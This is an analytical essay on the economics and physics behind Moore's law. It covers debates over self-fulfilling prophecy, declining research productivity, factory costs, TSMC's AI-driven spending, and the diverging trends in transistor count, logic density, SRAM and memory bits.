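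Myhrvold's figures don't quite show that software grew faster than a doubling every two years. Microsoft's BASIC grew from 4,000 lines in 1975 to about half a million 20 years later, a 125-fold increase, while doubling every two years would have produced a 1,024-fold increase. Word grew from 27,000 lines in 1982 to about two million by the mid-1990s, which is close to a two-year doubling but not faster. Software did use up much of what the chipmakers supplied. Customers' expectations may have helped set the pace, but Schaller wrote that this hypothesis was "still far from being validated or disproved".

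Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore deliberately designed the law as a tool and used it to push his engineers at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and outcompete other firms. In this account, Intel could keep pace with the law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry and then helped establish the national and international roadmaps.

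Intel particularly needed a widely accepted forecast. As Mody explains, Moore kept researchers at both his companies close to the factory floor and left long-range research to firms such as IBM and RCA. This helped Intel turn research into products quickly, but it also made Intel depend on work that other firms had to pay for. The forecast gave those firms a reason to do the work on time.

Moore remembered the early years differently. In 2005 he said he didn't think anybody had been planning a business around his 1975 forecast. He may have been modest, and his 1965 article was plainly meant to sell integrated circuits. But his memory is compatible with Lécuyer's account if chipmakers gradually came to use the law for planning. Shared belief would then explain much more about the years after 1980 than about the two decades before.

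Those who see Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy also disagree about how much choice the industry had. The historian David Brock compares the law to an act of Congress, because the leading firms in effect agreed to maintain it. Mody thinks it is closer to an economic law such as supply and demand. Even chief executives feel bound by it, because each believes that competitors and suppliers are bound too.

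The writer Kevin Kelly takes nearly the opposite view, that the pace is inherent in the materials and people can do little to change it. On his site The Technium, he discusses an older trend curve that correctly predicted that the first satellite would launch in 1957, although the Soviet engineers who launched it worked in secret. Their secrecy makes deliberate coordination unlikely, but rivalry can keep two teams on similar schedules without any agreement.

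### Did chips ever follow one law?

Moore's law could only have been a self-fulfilling prophecy if it was definite enough for people to follow, and Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish technology researcher, argues that it never was. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) collects versions with doubling times of 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. The 2001 edition of the international roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, but used a three-year doubling time for its near-term forecasts of microprocessors. Over four decades, the difference between one-year and three-year doubling is a factor of about 100 million.

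Tuomi plotted every microprocessor on Intel's list from 1971 to 1999. In the first decade, the transistor count doubled about every 22 months, though irregularly. After the 80386 family arrived in the mid-1980s, the doubling time was about 33 months, and in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it was about 54 months. Doubling every 54 months gives 2.2-fold growth over five years, compared with 5.7-fold for doubling every two years.

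The count then rose sharply again, largely because Intel moved memory onto the processor. The first Celeron, in June 1998, had 7.5 million transistors. A second version a few months later had 19 million, and the added transistors made up memory that had previously been on separate chips or left out.

These findings weaken the idea of a steady law, but Tuomi's conclusion that it "never was valid" goes too far. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or almost exactly one every two years. Doubling the 1971 count every two years would have given a forecast of 52 million transistors for 2000, while doubling it every 18 months would have given nearly 1.5 billion.

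Tuomi's choice of chips also makes growth look slower within each period. Intel sold the Pentium II in 18 versions, and a later version of an old design adds a point to the graph without adding transistors. Moore's 1975 forecast was about the most complex chips on sale, so cheap and portable versions don't count against it, but they show how much the result depends on which chips the analyst includes.

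The choice of date matters as much. A manufacturer could buy a 16-kilobit DRAM in 1976, but Moore's original definition requires the lowest-cost year, which may have been as late as 1983. At a two-year doubling time, a seven-year shift changes a chip's position relative to the trend by a factor of 11.

Moore also chose which chips to plot, and he explained why. His 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. In 1979 he wrote that the industry had made nothing in those years that came close to what its factories could produce, because engineers could not design products that used so many components. On the 1979 version of the graph, most Intel chips from 1977 and 1978 fall below the line, which Moore by then called a limit, by a factor of ten to a thousand.

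Most readers saw a simpler version of the 1975 graph. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted it in popular articles in 1977, with a caption that no longer mentioned that the circuits were selected for their complexity. Tuomi noticed that, in the 1975 revision, Moore divided up the growth as though the newest chip had 64,000 components, although he had plotted it at about 32,000. The share that Moore credited to cleverness should therefore be about 50-fold instead of 100-fold.

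The law's definition continued to change with the industry. By 1995 Moore plotted only DRAMs and microprocessors, which had become more uniform, making a regular trend easier to find. Across 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, transistor density doubled about every 26 months, a trend that explains 76 percent of the variation. Density leaves out the growth in chip size, so the number of bits per chip rose faster. Nobody had forecast the 26-month rate, and people called it "Moore's law" only after they had seen it.

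Tuomi's own explanation is demand. Chipmakers repeatedly produced more than existing customers wanted, and each time a new market appeared, first calculators, then larger computers, then the personal computer, then the internet. When demand failed in the mid-1980s, technical progress was not enough to keep Intel in the memory business. Intel had a leading design for the one-megabit DRAM, but it left because it would have had to spend $400 million on factories in a market where nobody was making money.

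That episode shows that a firm keeping pace with Moore's law can still decide to stop. But other firms carried on, and Tuomi's account allows belief in the law a larger role than he admits. He describes chipmakers setting prices below their current costs in the hope that Moore's law would hold and make those prices profitable. Firms that do this have to cut their costs on schedule or lose money, which is one way that expecting Moore's law to hold can help make it hold.

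### Why expectation did not work for cars

Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, accept that Moore's law became a design objective, but they find self-fulfilment unsatisfying as an explanation because it should also work for other products. Carmakers, too, depend on many suppliers, compete fiercely and would profit from a car whose efficiency doubled every two years. A roadmap for such a car would fail because no engineer could carry it out. Denning and Lewis point instead to the chip's many identical parts, and Brooks's explanation, that a bit can use ever less material, supports the same conclusion.

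Schaller reports Mead's observation that disk drives for personal computers went from megabytes to gigabytes in roughly a decade, a thousandfold increase. Disk drives store bits magnetically, so their capacity did not depend on transistor density, but like chips, they benefit when a bit takes up less space. This suggests that the kind of product matters more than the existence of a famous forecast.

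Denning and Lewis also ask how growth could continue outside the chip. The speed of a supercomputer depends on at least eight technologies besides the chip, including memory, cooling and the connections between processors. Its users must also have problems that keep it busy. Supercomputers have still become exponentially faster since 1940, and this growth began well before there were chips or a Moore's law to plan around.

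### Which explanation accounts for what

| Explanation | Regular pace | Two years rather than five | Chips but not cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms work to a shared date | Yes, mainly after 1980 | No, other dates would also work | No |
| Rivals punish delay | Yes | Partly, by favouring the fastest affordable pace | No |
| Analysts choose the data and redefine the law | Only why the pace looks smoother than it was | No | No |
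| A bit can use less material, and parts are identical | No | No | Yes |

The table does little to explain the two-year rate. Belief in the forecast can't have set the initial rate, because the number of components per chip was already doubling every year before Moore published anything. In 1975 he expected that pace to last for several more years, but it slowed at once when the CCD memories failed. This was a poor test of whether the forecast was self-fulfilling, since few firms were planning around it at the time, but it shows that a technical setback could change the rate.

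The 2001 roadmap is a better test because firms did use it. It assumed that transistors per microprocessor would double every three years. At that rate, the Pentium 4's 42 million transistors in 2000 would have become about 106 million by 2004, but Intel's Pentium M had about 140 million that year. Two chips are weak evidence, and much of the increase was memory. If the pattern is general, though, manufacturers treated the roadmap as a minimum and raced to beat it, which competition explains better than a shared belief in the published rate.

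Firms' spending could help show whether the pace came from the technology itself, rather than from belief in the forecast or from competition. If the pace simply reflects what the technology makes easy, progress should slow when the work gets harder, whereas firms committed to a date would hire more engineers and spend more to meet it. Research effort has risen steeply over the decades, which suggests that firms worked to maintain the pace, though rivals without a shared forecast might have done the same.

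Separating the effect of belief in Moore's law from the effect of competition would require a period when chipmakers still competed but no longer had shared target dates. The end of the international roadmap did not create such a period, because IEEE had already announced its replacement. TSMC also now publishes dates for its own nodes years in advance, so suppliers have never had to work without a schedule.

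## How much research and capital does continued progress take, and who pays?

For decades chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but each doubling took more research than the one before. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Factories have also become so expensive that only three companies still make the most advanced logic chips in volume. Chip sales have to cover the cost of both research and factories, and AI is now the main reason those sales are growing.

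### Research effort since 1971

The 18-fold figure comes from four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

Research effort is measured here as the total research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment from around the world, divided each year by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is roughly the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Correcting only for inflation would have exaggerated the rise in effort, because skilled wages grow faster than prices, so a laboratory with a constant staff costs more each year even after inflation. The measure also adjusts for talent. If firms hire the best people first, later recruits earn less and so add less to the total.

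Bloom and colleagues assumed a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year since 1971, compounded continuously. This is a doubling every two years, or 41 percent a year when compounded annually. They call this the growth of chip density, but their graph shows the number of transistors per processor.

Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. It fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

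Estimates of research spending depend on which research is included. Large firms work on many things besides chips, and even chip firms branch out. Semiconductors made up 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010. The narrow measure in the table therefore multiplies each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. The broad measure includes all spending by specialised chip firms and applies the patent shares only to conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. Two rows also halve the spending of conglomerates and of newer firms that mainly make memory or chips for televisions and cars.

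| Measure of research | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Fall in research productivity per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10.3 years |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 14.5 years |
| Narrow, some firms halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 12.3 years |
| Broad, some firms halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 9.1 years |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 5.1 years |

Intel's figure mostly reflects the company's own growth, because Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 percent of the industry's research. For the industry as a whole, the plausible increase is 8-fold to 26-fold.

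Bloom and colleagues consider several possible errors in their estimate. They could overstate the rise in research if they missed early work by firms that have since disappeared, so they tried to include forgotten firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Ideas borrowed from other fields would make chip research look more productive than it was, so this borrowing can't explain the decline in research productivity. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, in which case doubling their number wouldn't double the number of ideas. With a moderate allowance for this duplication, research productivity still falls by 5.1 percent a year.

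Another problem is that the method assumes constant growth, so any rise in research spending lowers measured productivity by the same factor, whatever the money was for. Chip firms also paid for lower power use, faster circuits and new products, which the transistor count doesn't measure. Some of the 18-fold rise in effort probably went toward these improvements. The narrow measure excludes some of that spending, but it can't separate research on smaller transistors from other semiconductor research.

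### Why research productivity fell so fast

Chips improved faster than almost anything else, so it seems odd that research on them became less productive so quickly. Bloom and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which research productivity depends on how far the technology has already come:

research productivity = constant × A^(−β).

Here A is the transistor count, and β measures how quickly progress makes further progress harder. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year while A grew by 35 percent, so β is 0.068 / 0.35, or about 0.19. Each doubling of the transistor count therefore takes 2^0.19, or about 1.14, times as much research as the one before. There were 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so the research needed for each doubling rose about 18-fold over that period.

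Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole. At that value, one doubling of productivity makes the next about ten times as hard. Their estimates for corn yields are higher, between 4.5 and 7.2. Per doubling, chip research therefore gets harder more slowly than research elsewhere. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because firms kept increasing their effort and went through so many doublings.

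### What would happen if research effort stopped growing

The same model gives a forecast for an industry that holds its research effort constant. Set A to 1 on the day effort stops growing. The growth rate is then

g = c × A^(−β),

where c is the growth rate on that day, 0.35. Since A grows at the rate g, the quantity A^β grows by β × c = 0.068 each year, a constant amount. After t years it equals 1 + 0.068t, which gives

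g = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068t).

After ten years g is 0.35 / 1.68, or 0.21. Progress continues, but the doubling time has lengthened from 2 years to 3.3, or by about seven weeks every year. The middle row of the next table shows the same model with effort that keeps growing at half its past rate.

| Growth of research effort | Doubling time after 10 years | Doubling time after 20 years | Rise in transistor count over 10 years |
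|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% a year, as before | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 32-fold |
| 3.4% a year | 2.6 years | 3.0 years | 21-fold |
| None | 3.3 years | 4.7 years | 14-fold |

The result does not depend much on how Bloom and colleagues counted research. After ten years of constant effort, the doubling time is 2.9 years with the narrow measure and 3.5 years with the broad measure in the earlier table.

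The projected doubling time is more sensitive to why research productivity fell. In the model, productivity falls because of the progress already made, so when progress slows, the decline slows too. If productivity instead fell by 6.8 percent every year regardless of progress, the doubling time would reach 3.9 years after ten years. If part of the decline came from crowding, as more researchers duplicated one another's work, holding their number constant would prevent some of the decline. With the allowance for duplication described above, the doubling time would be about 3.0 years.

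The calculation also assumes that β stays at 0.19, so that no physical limit suddenly makes research much harder and no new technology makes it easier. Forty-three years of fairly steady growth are evidence that β was constant in the past, but no such limit was reached in those years.

Finally, the formula requires growth to start at 35 percent a year. That rate may still be reasonable for the number of transistors in a package, but it is far too high for density at the leading edge, where TSMC's step from N2 to A14 will add only about 20 percent in roughly three years. Applying the formula to density would require a new starting rate and probably a new β.

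If skilled wages rise by 3 to 4 percent a year, research budgets have to rise at the same rate to keep research effort constant. To keep up the old pace of Moore's law, budgets would have to grow by 10 or 11 percent a year.

### Rock's law and the cost of a factory

Research takes less money than capital investment. Over the five years to 2025, TSMC spent $30 billion on research and development and $167 billion on capital, mostly factories and the machines in them, according to *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Some of that capital spending also funds research, because the price of a lithography machine helps pay for its maker's research.

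Rock's law is the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. It is named after Arthur Rock, the investor who arranged Intel's first financing. Rising factory costs don't necessarily make transistors more expensive. If a chip holds four times as many transistors after four years, and a factory that makes the same number of chips costs twice as much, the capital cost per transistor halves.

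Rock's law has overestimated how fast the cost of a chip factory would grow. In the mid-1980s Intel declined to spend $400 million on memory factories. If that cost had doubled every four years, as the law predicts, it would have reached nearly $500 billion by 2026. In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, which chief executive C.C. Wei said would probably pay for four or more factories, including packaging plants. That is an average of at most $25 billion each, not adjusted for inflation. Growth from $400 million to $25 billion is six doublings in about 41 years, or one every seven years. If Intel's $400 million would have built two factories, the doubling time would be about six years.

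Costs are still rising, though. In January, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that building capacity for a thousand wafers a month takes substantially more capital at the N2 node than at N3, and will take still more at A14. He attributed the increases to more expensive machines and more complex processes.

### Why so few manufacturers remain

A factory's cost hardly depends on how well its chips sell, so the owner needs enough volume to spread it. If a $25 billion factory runs for five years at 50,000 wafers a month, it makes three million wafers, at a capital cost of about $8,300 each. At 10,000 wafers a month, the capital cost is about $42,000 each. A company with few sales could build a smaller factory, but it would still have to pay the full cost of developing the manufacturing process, which is the same however many wafers it makes.

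In the early 2000s, more than 20 companies made leading-edge chips. Each new node required a larger investment, and at each one some firms decided their own sales could not support it. In 2009, the processor designer AMD spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing a 7 nm process in 2018. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make leading-edge logic chips.

Money alone does not let a newcomer compete quickly. When an analyst asked in July about competition from a profitable Samsung and a government-backed Intel, Wei answered that a customer needs about five years to learn a new manufacturing process, make test chips and wait for capacity. By October, TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, a factory project led by Elon Musk, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared plant, according to 张's transcript of that month's earnings call.

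With only three manufacturers of advanced chips left, there is less of the competition that helped keep the industry on schedule. A delay at the leader could hold back most of these chips for a year or more, because customers can't easily move their designs to another manufacturer.

### How foundries and design software spread the cost

TSMC opened in 1987 as a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms to sell. Its customers include Nvidia, Apple and AMD, which design chips but own no leading-edge factories. A foundry can combine orders from many such firms to fill a factory that none could fill alone. It can also move capacity between markets. Smartphones still brought in 29 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so phone buyers helped pay for processes that AI chips also use.

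Design has a similar problem, because the work would grow with the transistor count if engineers placed each transistor themselves. At one transistor per second, laying out the 80 billion on an H100 would take one person about 2,500 years. Intel's early engineers drew their circuits by hand. Today, engineers describe what a circuit should do in a programming language, and electronic design automation software turns that description into gates, places them and routes the wires between them. Designers also reuse finished blocks, such as processor cores, which they can license from other companies.

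A few suppliers, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell chip-design software to nearly the whole industry, so each customer pays only part of the cost of developing it. A small company can therefore design an advanced chip without writing its own tools or owning a factory. It still has to pay for engineers, testing and a set of masks, which is worthwhile only if it expects to sell many chips.

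AI could make chip design cheaper still. In 2021 researchers at Google reported that a program trained by trial and error could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as engineers who took months. A group at the University of California San Diego rebuilt the method and found in 2023 that an older optimisation technique and a commercial program usually beat it. Google's team objected that the rebuilt version had skipped the training on earlier chips and used much less computing power. In 2025 Google also reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve computer code, had found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in one of the company's AI chips.

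Each of these gains is in a single step of chip design. A better layout can make a chip faster or get it to market sooner, but it does not shrink the transistors. To keep Moore's law going, AI would have to speed up work on materials, machines and manufacturing too.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves about every ten years, so an AI tool that doubled every researcher's output once would offset ten years of decline. To replace the growth of research effort, AI would have to raise output per researcher by about 7 percent every year. Economists would also need a new way to measure research effort, since dividing spending by human wages makes little sense if software does much of the research.

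### How AI demand pays for new factories

Chipmakers pay for most of this out of their own sales. Better chips bring in revenue, which pays for new factories and machines. The makers of those machines put part of their income into research for the next generation, which leads to better chips. Tuomi argued that this cycle continues only if there is demand for the chips from new markets. AI is now the largest such market.

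TSMC's spending plans show how quickly the sums have grown. In January 2026, the company forecast revenue growth of close to 30 percent for the year and planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion. By July, it expected growth slightly above 40 percent and had raised the budget to $60 billion to $64 billion. In October, it raised the growth forecast to 44 percent and kept the budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported.

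| TSMC | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $122 billion | About $176 billion (October forecast) |
| Capital spending | $40.9 billion | $60–64 billion (budget) |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | 34% | About 35% |
| High-performance computing, share of revenue | 58% | 68% (third quarter) |
| AI accelerators, share of revenue | "High-teens percent" | Not given |

TSMC's capital spending rises by about half in 2026 but hardly changes as a share of revenue. The company doesn't need to borrow to expand this fast. In the third quarter, its operations generated about 920 billion Taiwan dollars in cash, and its capital spending was 443 billion.

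AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, account for only part of these sales. TSMC's high-performance computing category also includes network chips and processors for personal computers and ordinary servers. In 2025, accelerators brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue. In January, TSMC forecast that revenue from accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year between 2024 and 2029. At that rate, they would bring in about a fifth of revenue in 2026. The true share is probably higher, because Wei said in July that the outlook had become stronger, though he declined to give a new number.

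AI accounts for a much larger share of TSMC's revenue growth than of its total revenue. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's quarterly revenue rose by $13 billion. Revenue from high-performance computing rose by about the same amount, so total revenue from everything else stayed roughly level. Some of the increase came from conventional processors, but Wei attributes their growth partly to AI, since AI agents need CPUs to run the programs they use.

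Governments pay a share too. Wei acknowledged in July that TSMC also receives government support, although the company doesn't announce it.

Most of the new money goes toward making more chips rather than better ones. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target capacity, but it is now building several more factories for its 3 nm node, which is no longer its newest. It also expects to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027. Research takes a much smaller share. TSMC's operating expenses, including research, were 7.8 percent of revenue in the third quarter, and its operating profit was 58.7 percent. It could double its research budget and still keep half its revenue as operating profit.

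Chipmakers can therefore afford the research needed to sustain Moore's law while AI sales grow this fast. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by nearly 25 percent a year from 2024 to 2029, more than twice the 10 or 11 percent a year that research budgets would have to grow. If revenue grew by only 5 percent a year, the share spent on research would have to double in about 14 years.

Chipmaking machines are currently scarcer than the money to buy them. ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 55 percent higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales*, 2026). The company expects full-year sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, with more than 45 percent growth in EUV, and some customers are already discussing machines for 2029 and 2030 (金融界, *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向*, 2026).

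ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). At that pace, its yearly output would double in about 2.6 years. ASML now says its planned capacity for both years will not fully meet demand, and it is looking for ways to add more, according to *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026). TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck in its own expansion, because it plans with its suppliers well in advance. If TSMC is right, the shortage will mainly affect its competitors, which would concentrate the industry further.

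TSMC has to commit this money years before it knows whether demand will be there. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he could not rule out a dip before then. He also discounts his customers' forecasts, since each customer believes its own but the combined total is more than the market can hold: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC therefore sends its own staff to check whether American data centres are being built on time and have enough power.

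If AI demand fell, chip supply would respond sooner than chip technology. TSMC could postpone new factories within months, because it schedules construction according to market conditions. The nodes due by 2029 are already far along in development, so a cut in research would mostly delay later nodes.

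## Why do transistor counts, transistor density and memory bits show different trends?

A chip designer can get more transistors by packing them more tightly or by using more silicon:

transistor count = transistor density × area.

A chip's transistor count is its transistor density multiplied by its area, so if density doubles twice while area doubles once, the count doubles three times. Manufacturers such as TSMC largely determine density, while their customers choose the area.

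Chip size depends mainly on what buyers will pay. The processor in Apple's iPhone 12 measures 88 square millimetres, since a phone chip has to be cheap and run on a battery. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip also from 2020, measures 826 square millimetres. The start-up Cerebras used nearly a whole wafer for one processor, the WSE-2, which measures 46,225 square millimetres and has 2.6 trillion transistors, 48 times as many as the A100. TSMC made both the A100 and the WSE-2 on its 7 nm process, and the WSE-2 is less dense.

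Unlike Cerebras, most designers keep each die within the 858-square-millimetre field that a lithography machine exposes at once. High-NA machines halve that field, so density would have to double for a full-field die to hold as many transistors as before. Intel already makes laptop chips with High-NA machines, as TechSpot reports, but laptop chips are small enough that the smaller field doesn't matter much.

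### Count and density in Nvidia's GPUs

Nvidia reports that its 2017 AI chip, the V100, had 21.1 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, by Nvidia engineers Tirumala and Wong (2024), gives the figures for its successors. The densities in the last column are transistor counts divided by chip area.

| GPU | Year | TSMC process | Transistors | Silicon area | Millions of transistors per mm² |
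|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 21.1 billion | 815 mm² | 26 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54 billion | 826 mm² | 65 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4N (5 nm family) | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4NP (5 nm family) | 208 billion | More than 1,600 mm² | At most 130 |

Between the V100 and the B200, the transistor count rose 9.9-fold, or 3.3 doublings in seven years. That is one doubling every 2.1 years, about the pace of Moore's law. Density rose only about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, one every 3.0 years. The remaining doubling came from area, because the B200 consists of two dies in one package.

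Nvidia gives only a minimum for the B200's area. If each of its two dies filled the whole exposure field, they would cover 1,716 square millimetres in total, and the doubling time for transistor density would be 3.1 years, so knowing the exact area would make little difference to the doubling time.

The choice of end date matters much more. The V100, A100 and H100 are almost the same size, so transistor count and density both doubled every 2.6 years between 2017 and 2022. Over the next two years, the count rose 2.6-fold, a doubling time of about 17 months, while density rose by a third at most. Nvidia had put a second die in the package, but the manufacturing process had barely changed. Someone who fitted a line to the transistor count alone might wrongly conclude that chip technology sped up after 2022.

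Whether two dies make one chip is partly a matter of convention. Nvidia sold boards with two GPU dies in the 2010s, but a fairly slow switch connected them. The B200's dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, and software can treat them as a single GPU. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) counts every multi-die product as one GPU. This is reasonable for measuring what a customer buys, but not for measuring how small transistors have become.

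Larger chips also accounted for much of the earlier growth in transistor counts. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,250 transistors on 12 square millimetres. From the 4004 to the A100, the count doubled 24.5 times in 49 years, but density doubled only 18.4 times, or once every 2.7 years. The familiar figure of 25 doublings in half a century refers to the count, not density. Chip area grew 69-fold over that time, until the largest chips filled the exposure field.

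A three-year doubling time for density is thus not much slower than the historical average. Density growth has slowed in the newer nodes. According to Nvidia, its 2026 GPU, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors and, like the B200, two compute dies. That is 62 percent more transistors than the B200 has, which implies a doubling time of 2.9 years. Rubin also has separate input and output dies, and without their areas it is impossible to tell how much of the increase comes from higher density.

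Growth in the transistor count could speed up again. TSMC (2026) plans a package for 2028 that holds about ten large compute dies. Going from two dies to ten would add 2.3 doublings, or nearly five years of growth at the old pace, even if transistors stopped shrinking.

### Why density has no single value

A processor contains logic, which calculates, and SRAM, which stores data near the logic. It also has wires, and circuits that send signals off the chip. These parts shrink at different rates.

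SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. At the 5 nm node, TSMC's densest SRAM cell, which holds one bit, took up 0.021 square micrometres. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that one version of the 3 nm node cut this by 5 percent, but that the version most customers were expected to use kept the old cell. TSMC's *Memory* gives 0.021 again for the 2 nm node. The 2 nm cell is therefore the same size as the 5 nm cell, although the node names suggest a sixfold reduction in area.

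The 2 nm node fits 38.1 million bits of memory into a square millimetre, about 1.1 times as many as the previous node. The memory cell is unchanged, so the improvement must come mainly from the surrounding circuits that read and write the cells. Cells alone would reach 47.6 million bits per square millimetre, so they fill about 80 percent of the area. If the surrounding circuits took up no space, density would rise by only another 25 percent.

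Intel's 18A process also has a high-density SRAM cell of 0.021 square micrometres, 12 percent smaller than the cell in Intel's previous process, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel 18A Node SRAM Density On-Par with TSMC* (2025).

Logic has continued to shrink faster than memory, so memory takes up a growing share of each chip's area. WikiChip Fuse illustrated this with a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM.

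| TSMC node | Whole chip | SRAM | SRAM's share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 255 mm² | 45 mm² | 18% |
| 5 nm | 56 mm² | 12.6 mm² | 22% |
| 3 nm | 44 mm² | 12.6 mm² | 29% |

From 5 nm to 3 nm, logic in this example becomes 1.38 times as dense, but the whole chip only 1.27 times. If memory takes up a share m of the area and doesn't shrink, while logic density rises by a factor g, then

density gain for the whole chip = 1 / (m + (1 − m) / g).

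The next step is worse because m, the share of the chip's area taken up by SRAM, has grown to 29 percent. A 20 percent gain in logic density now makes the chip only 13 percent denser. Designers can include less SRAM, but the processor then has to fetch more data from slower DRAM. WikiChip Fuse expected this problem to affect some AI start-ups first, because SRAM covers much of their chips.

Wiring limits density too. Logic cells need wires above them, and if the wires don't fit, the designer has to spread the cells out. TSMC's A16 node frees space by putting the power wires on the back of the wafer, and its chips are 8 to 10 percent denser than N2P chips, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026).

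TSMC's roadmap implies that transistor density will grow about 1.5-fold between 3 nm, which entered volume production at the end of 2022, and A13, due in 2029. At that rate, density doubles about every 12 years. TSMC puts N2's chip density at more than 1.15 times that of 3 nm, and N2U, the last 2 nm version, adds only 2 to 3 percent to logic density. TSMC (2025) expects A14 to add about 20 percent, and A13 brings a further small gain. The 1.5-fold estimate is rough because TSMC quotes some of these gains for logic and others for a whole chip. No step on the roadmap is as large as the move from 12 nm to 7 nm, which alone contributed a factor of 2.5 to the fivefold rise in density from the V100 to the B200.

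### What a node name says about density

Even after node names stopped matching gate length, each new name still meant a doubling of density for a while, as in 90, 65, 45 and 32 nm. Later, some companies moved to the next name with little or no gain in density. Intel complained about this and called for a standard measure in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, an article by its engineer Mark Bohr on TelecomTV.

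Bohr's proposal was a weighted average of two common circuits, a small one (the NAND gate) and a large one (a flip-flop, which stores a bit between clock ticks):

logic density = 0.6 × (transistors per mm² in a NAND gate) + 0.4 × (transistors per mm² in a flip-flop).

He wanted manufacturers to report the size of their SRAM cell separately. The formula allows a fair comparison of processes, but it describes tightly packed cells and leaves out most of what lowers the density of a real chip. In 2021 Intel stopped disputing how nodes were named and renamed its own, so its improved 10 nm process became "Intel 7".

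All About Industries cites estimates of this kind by the analysis firm TechInsights. The estimates are 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's N2, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's 2 nm process. Intel's logic is 24 percent less dense than TSMC's, although the name 18A, which stands for 18 ångströms (1.8 nm), implies the smallest transistors of the three. The Intel and TSMC processes have the same SRAM density.

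In 2020 a group of engineers proposed replacing the node name with three densities, for logic, main memory and the connections between them. The best technology of that year would have scored 38 million logic transistors, 383 million DRAM cells and 12,000 connections per square millimetre, according to Samuel Moore's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*. The industry kept its node names, but the three densities are more useful to a forecaster than a single number, because memory or connections can limit a computer even while its logic continues to improve.

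### How memory chips gained bits

The number of bits on a DRAM chip once grew faster than the number of transistors on a processor. Intel's first successful DRAM chip held 1,024 bits in 1970, and manufacturers reached a gigabit in about 2003. That is 20 doublings in 33 years, or one every 20 months. The next five doublings took until 2023, when Samsung announced a 32-gigabit chip, so each took about four years.

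Growth in DRAM density has slowed because of the capacitor in each memory cell. Manufacturers can shrink its footprint only by making it taller, and they are approaching capacitors a hundred times as tall as they are wide. Prices have also fallen more slowly. The research group AI Impacts estimated that the price of a gigabyte of DRAM fell tenfold every five years between 1957 and 2020, but that after 2010 the rate was closer to tenfold in 14 years. These rates correspond to doubling times for bits per dollar of 1.5 and 4.2 years.

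Flash memory escaped this problem for two reasons. A flash cell is a transistor that traps charge, and the trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on. By distinguishing several voltages, the chip can store more than one bit in each cell. But b bits require 2^b levels:

| Bits per cell | Levels to distinguish | Gain over one bit fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
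| 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 25% |

Each additional bit per memory cell increases capacity by a smaller percentage and about halves the spacing between voltage levels. It also makes the cell slower to write and quicker to wear out, so adding more bits per cell can increase density little further.

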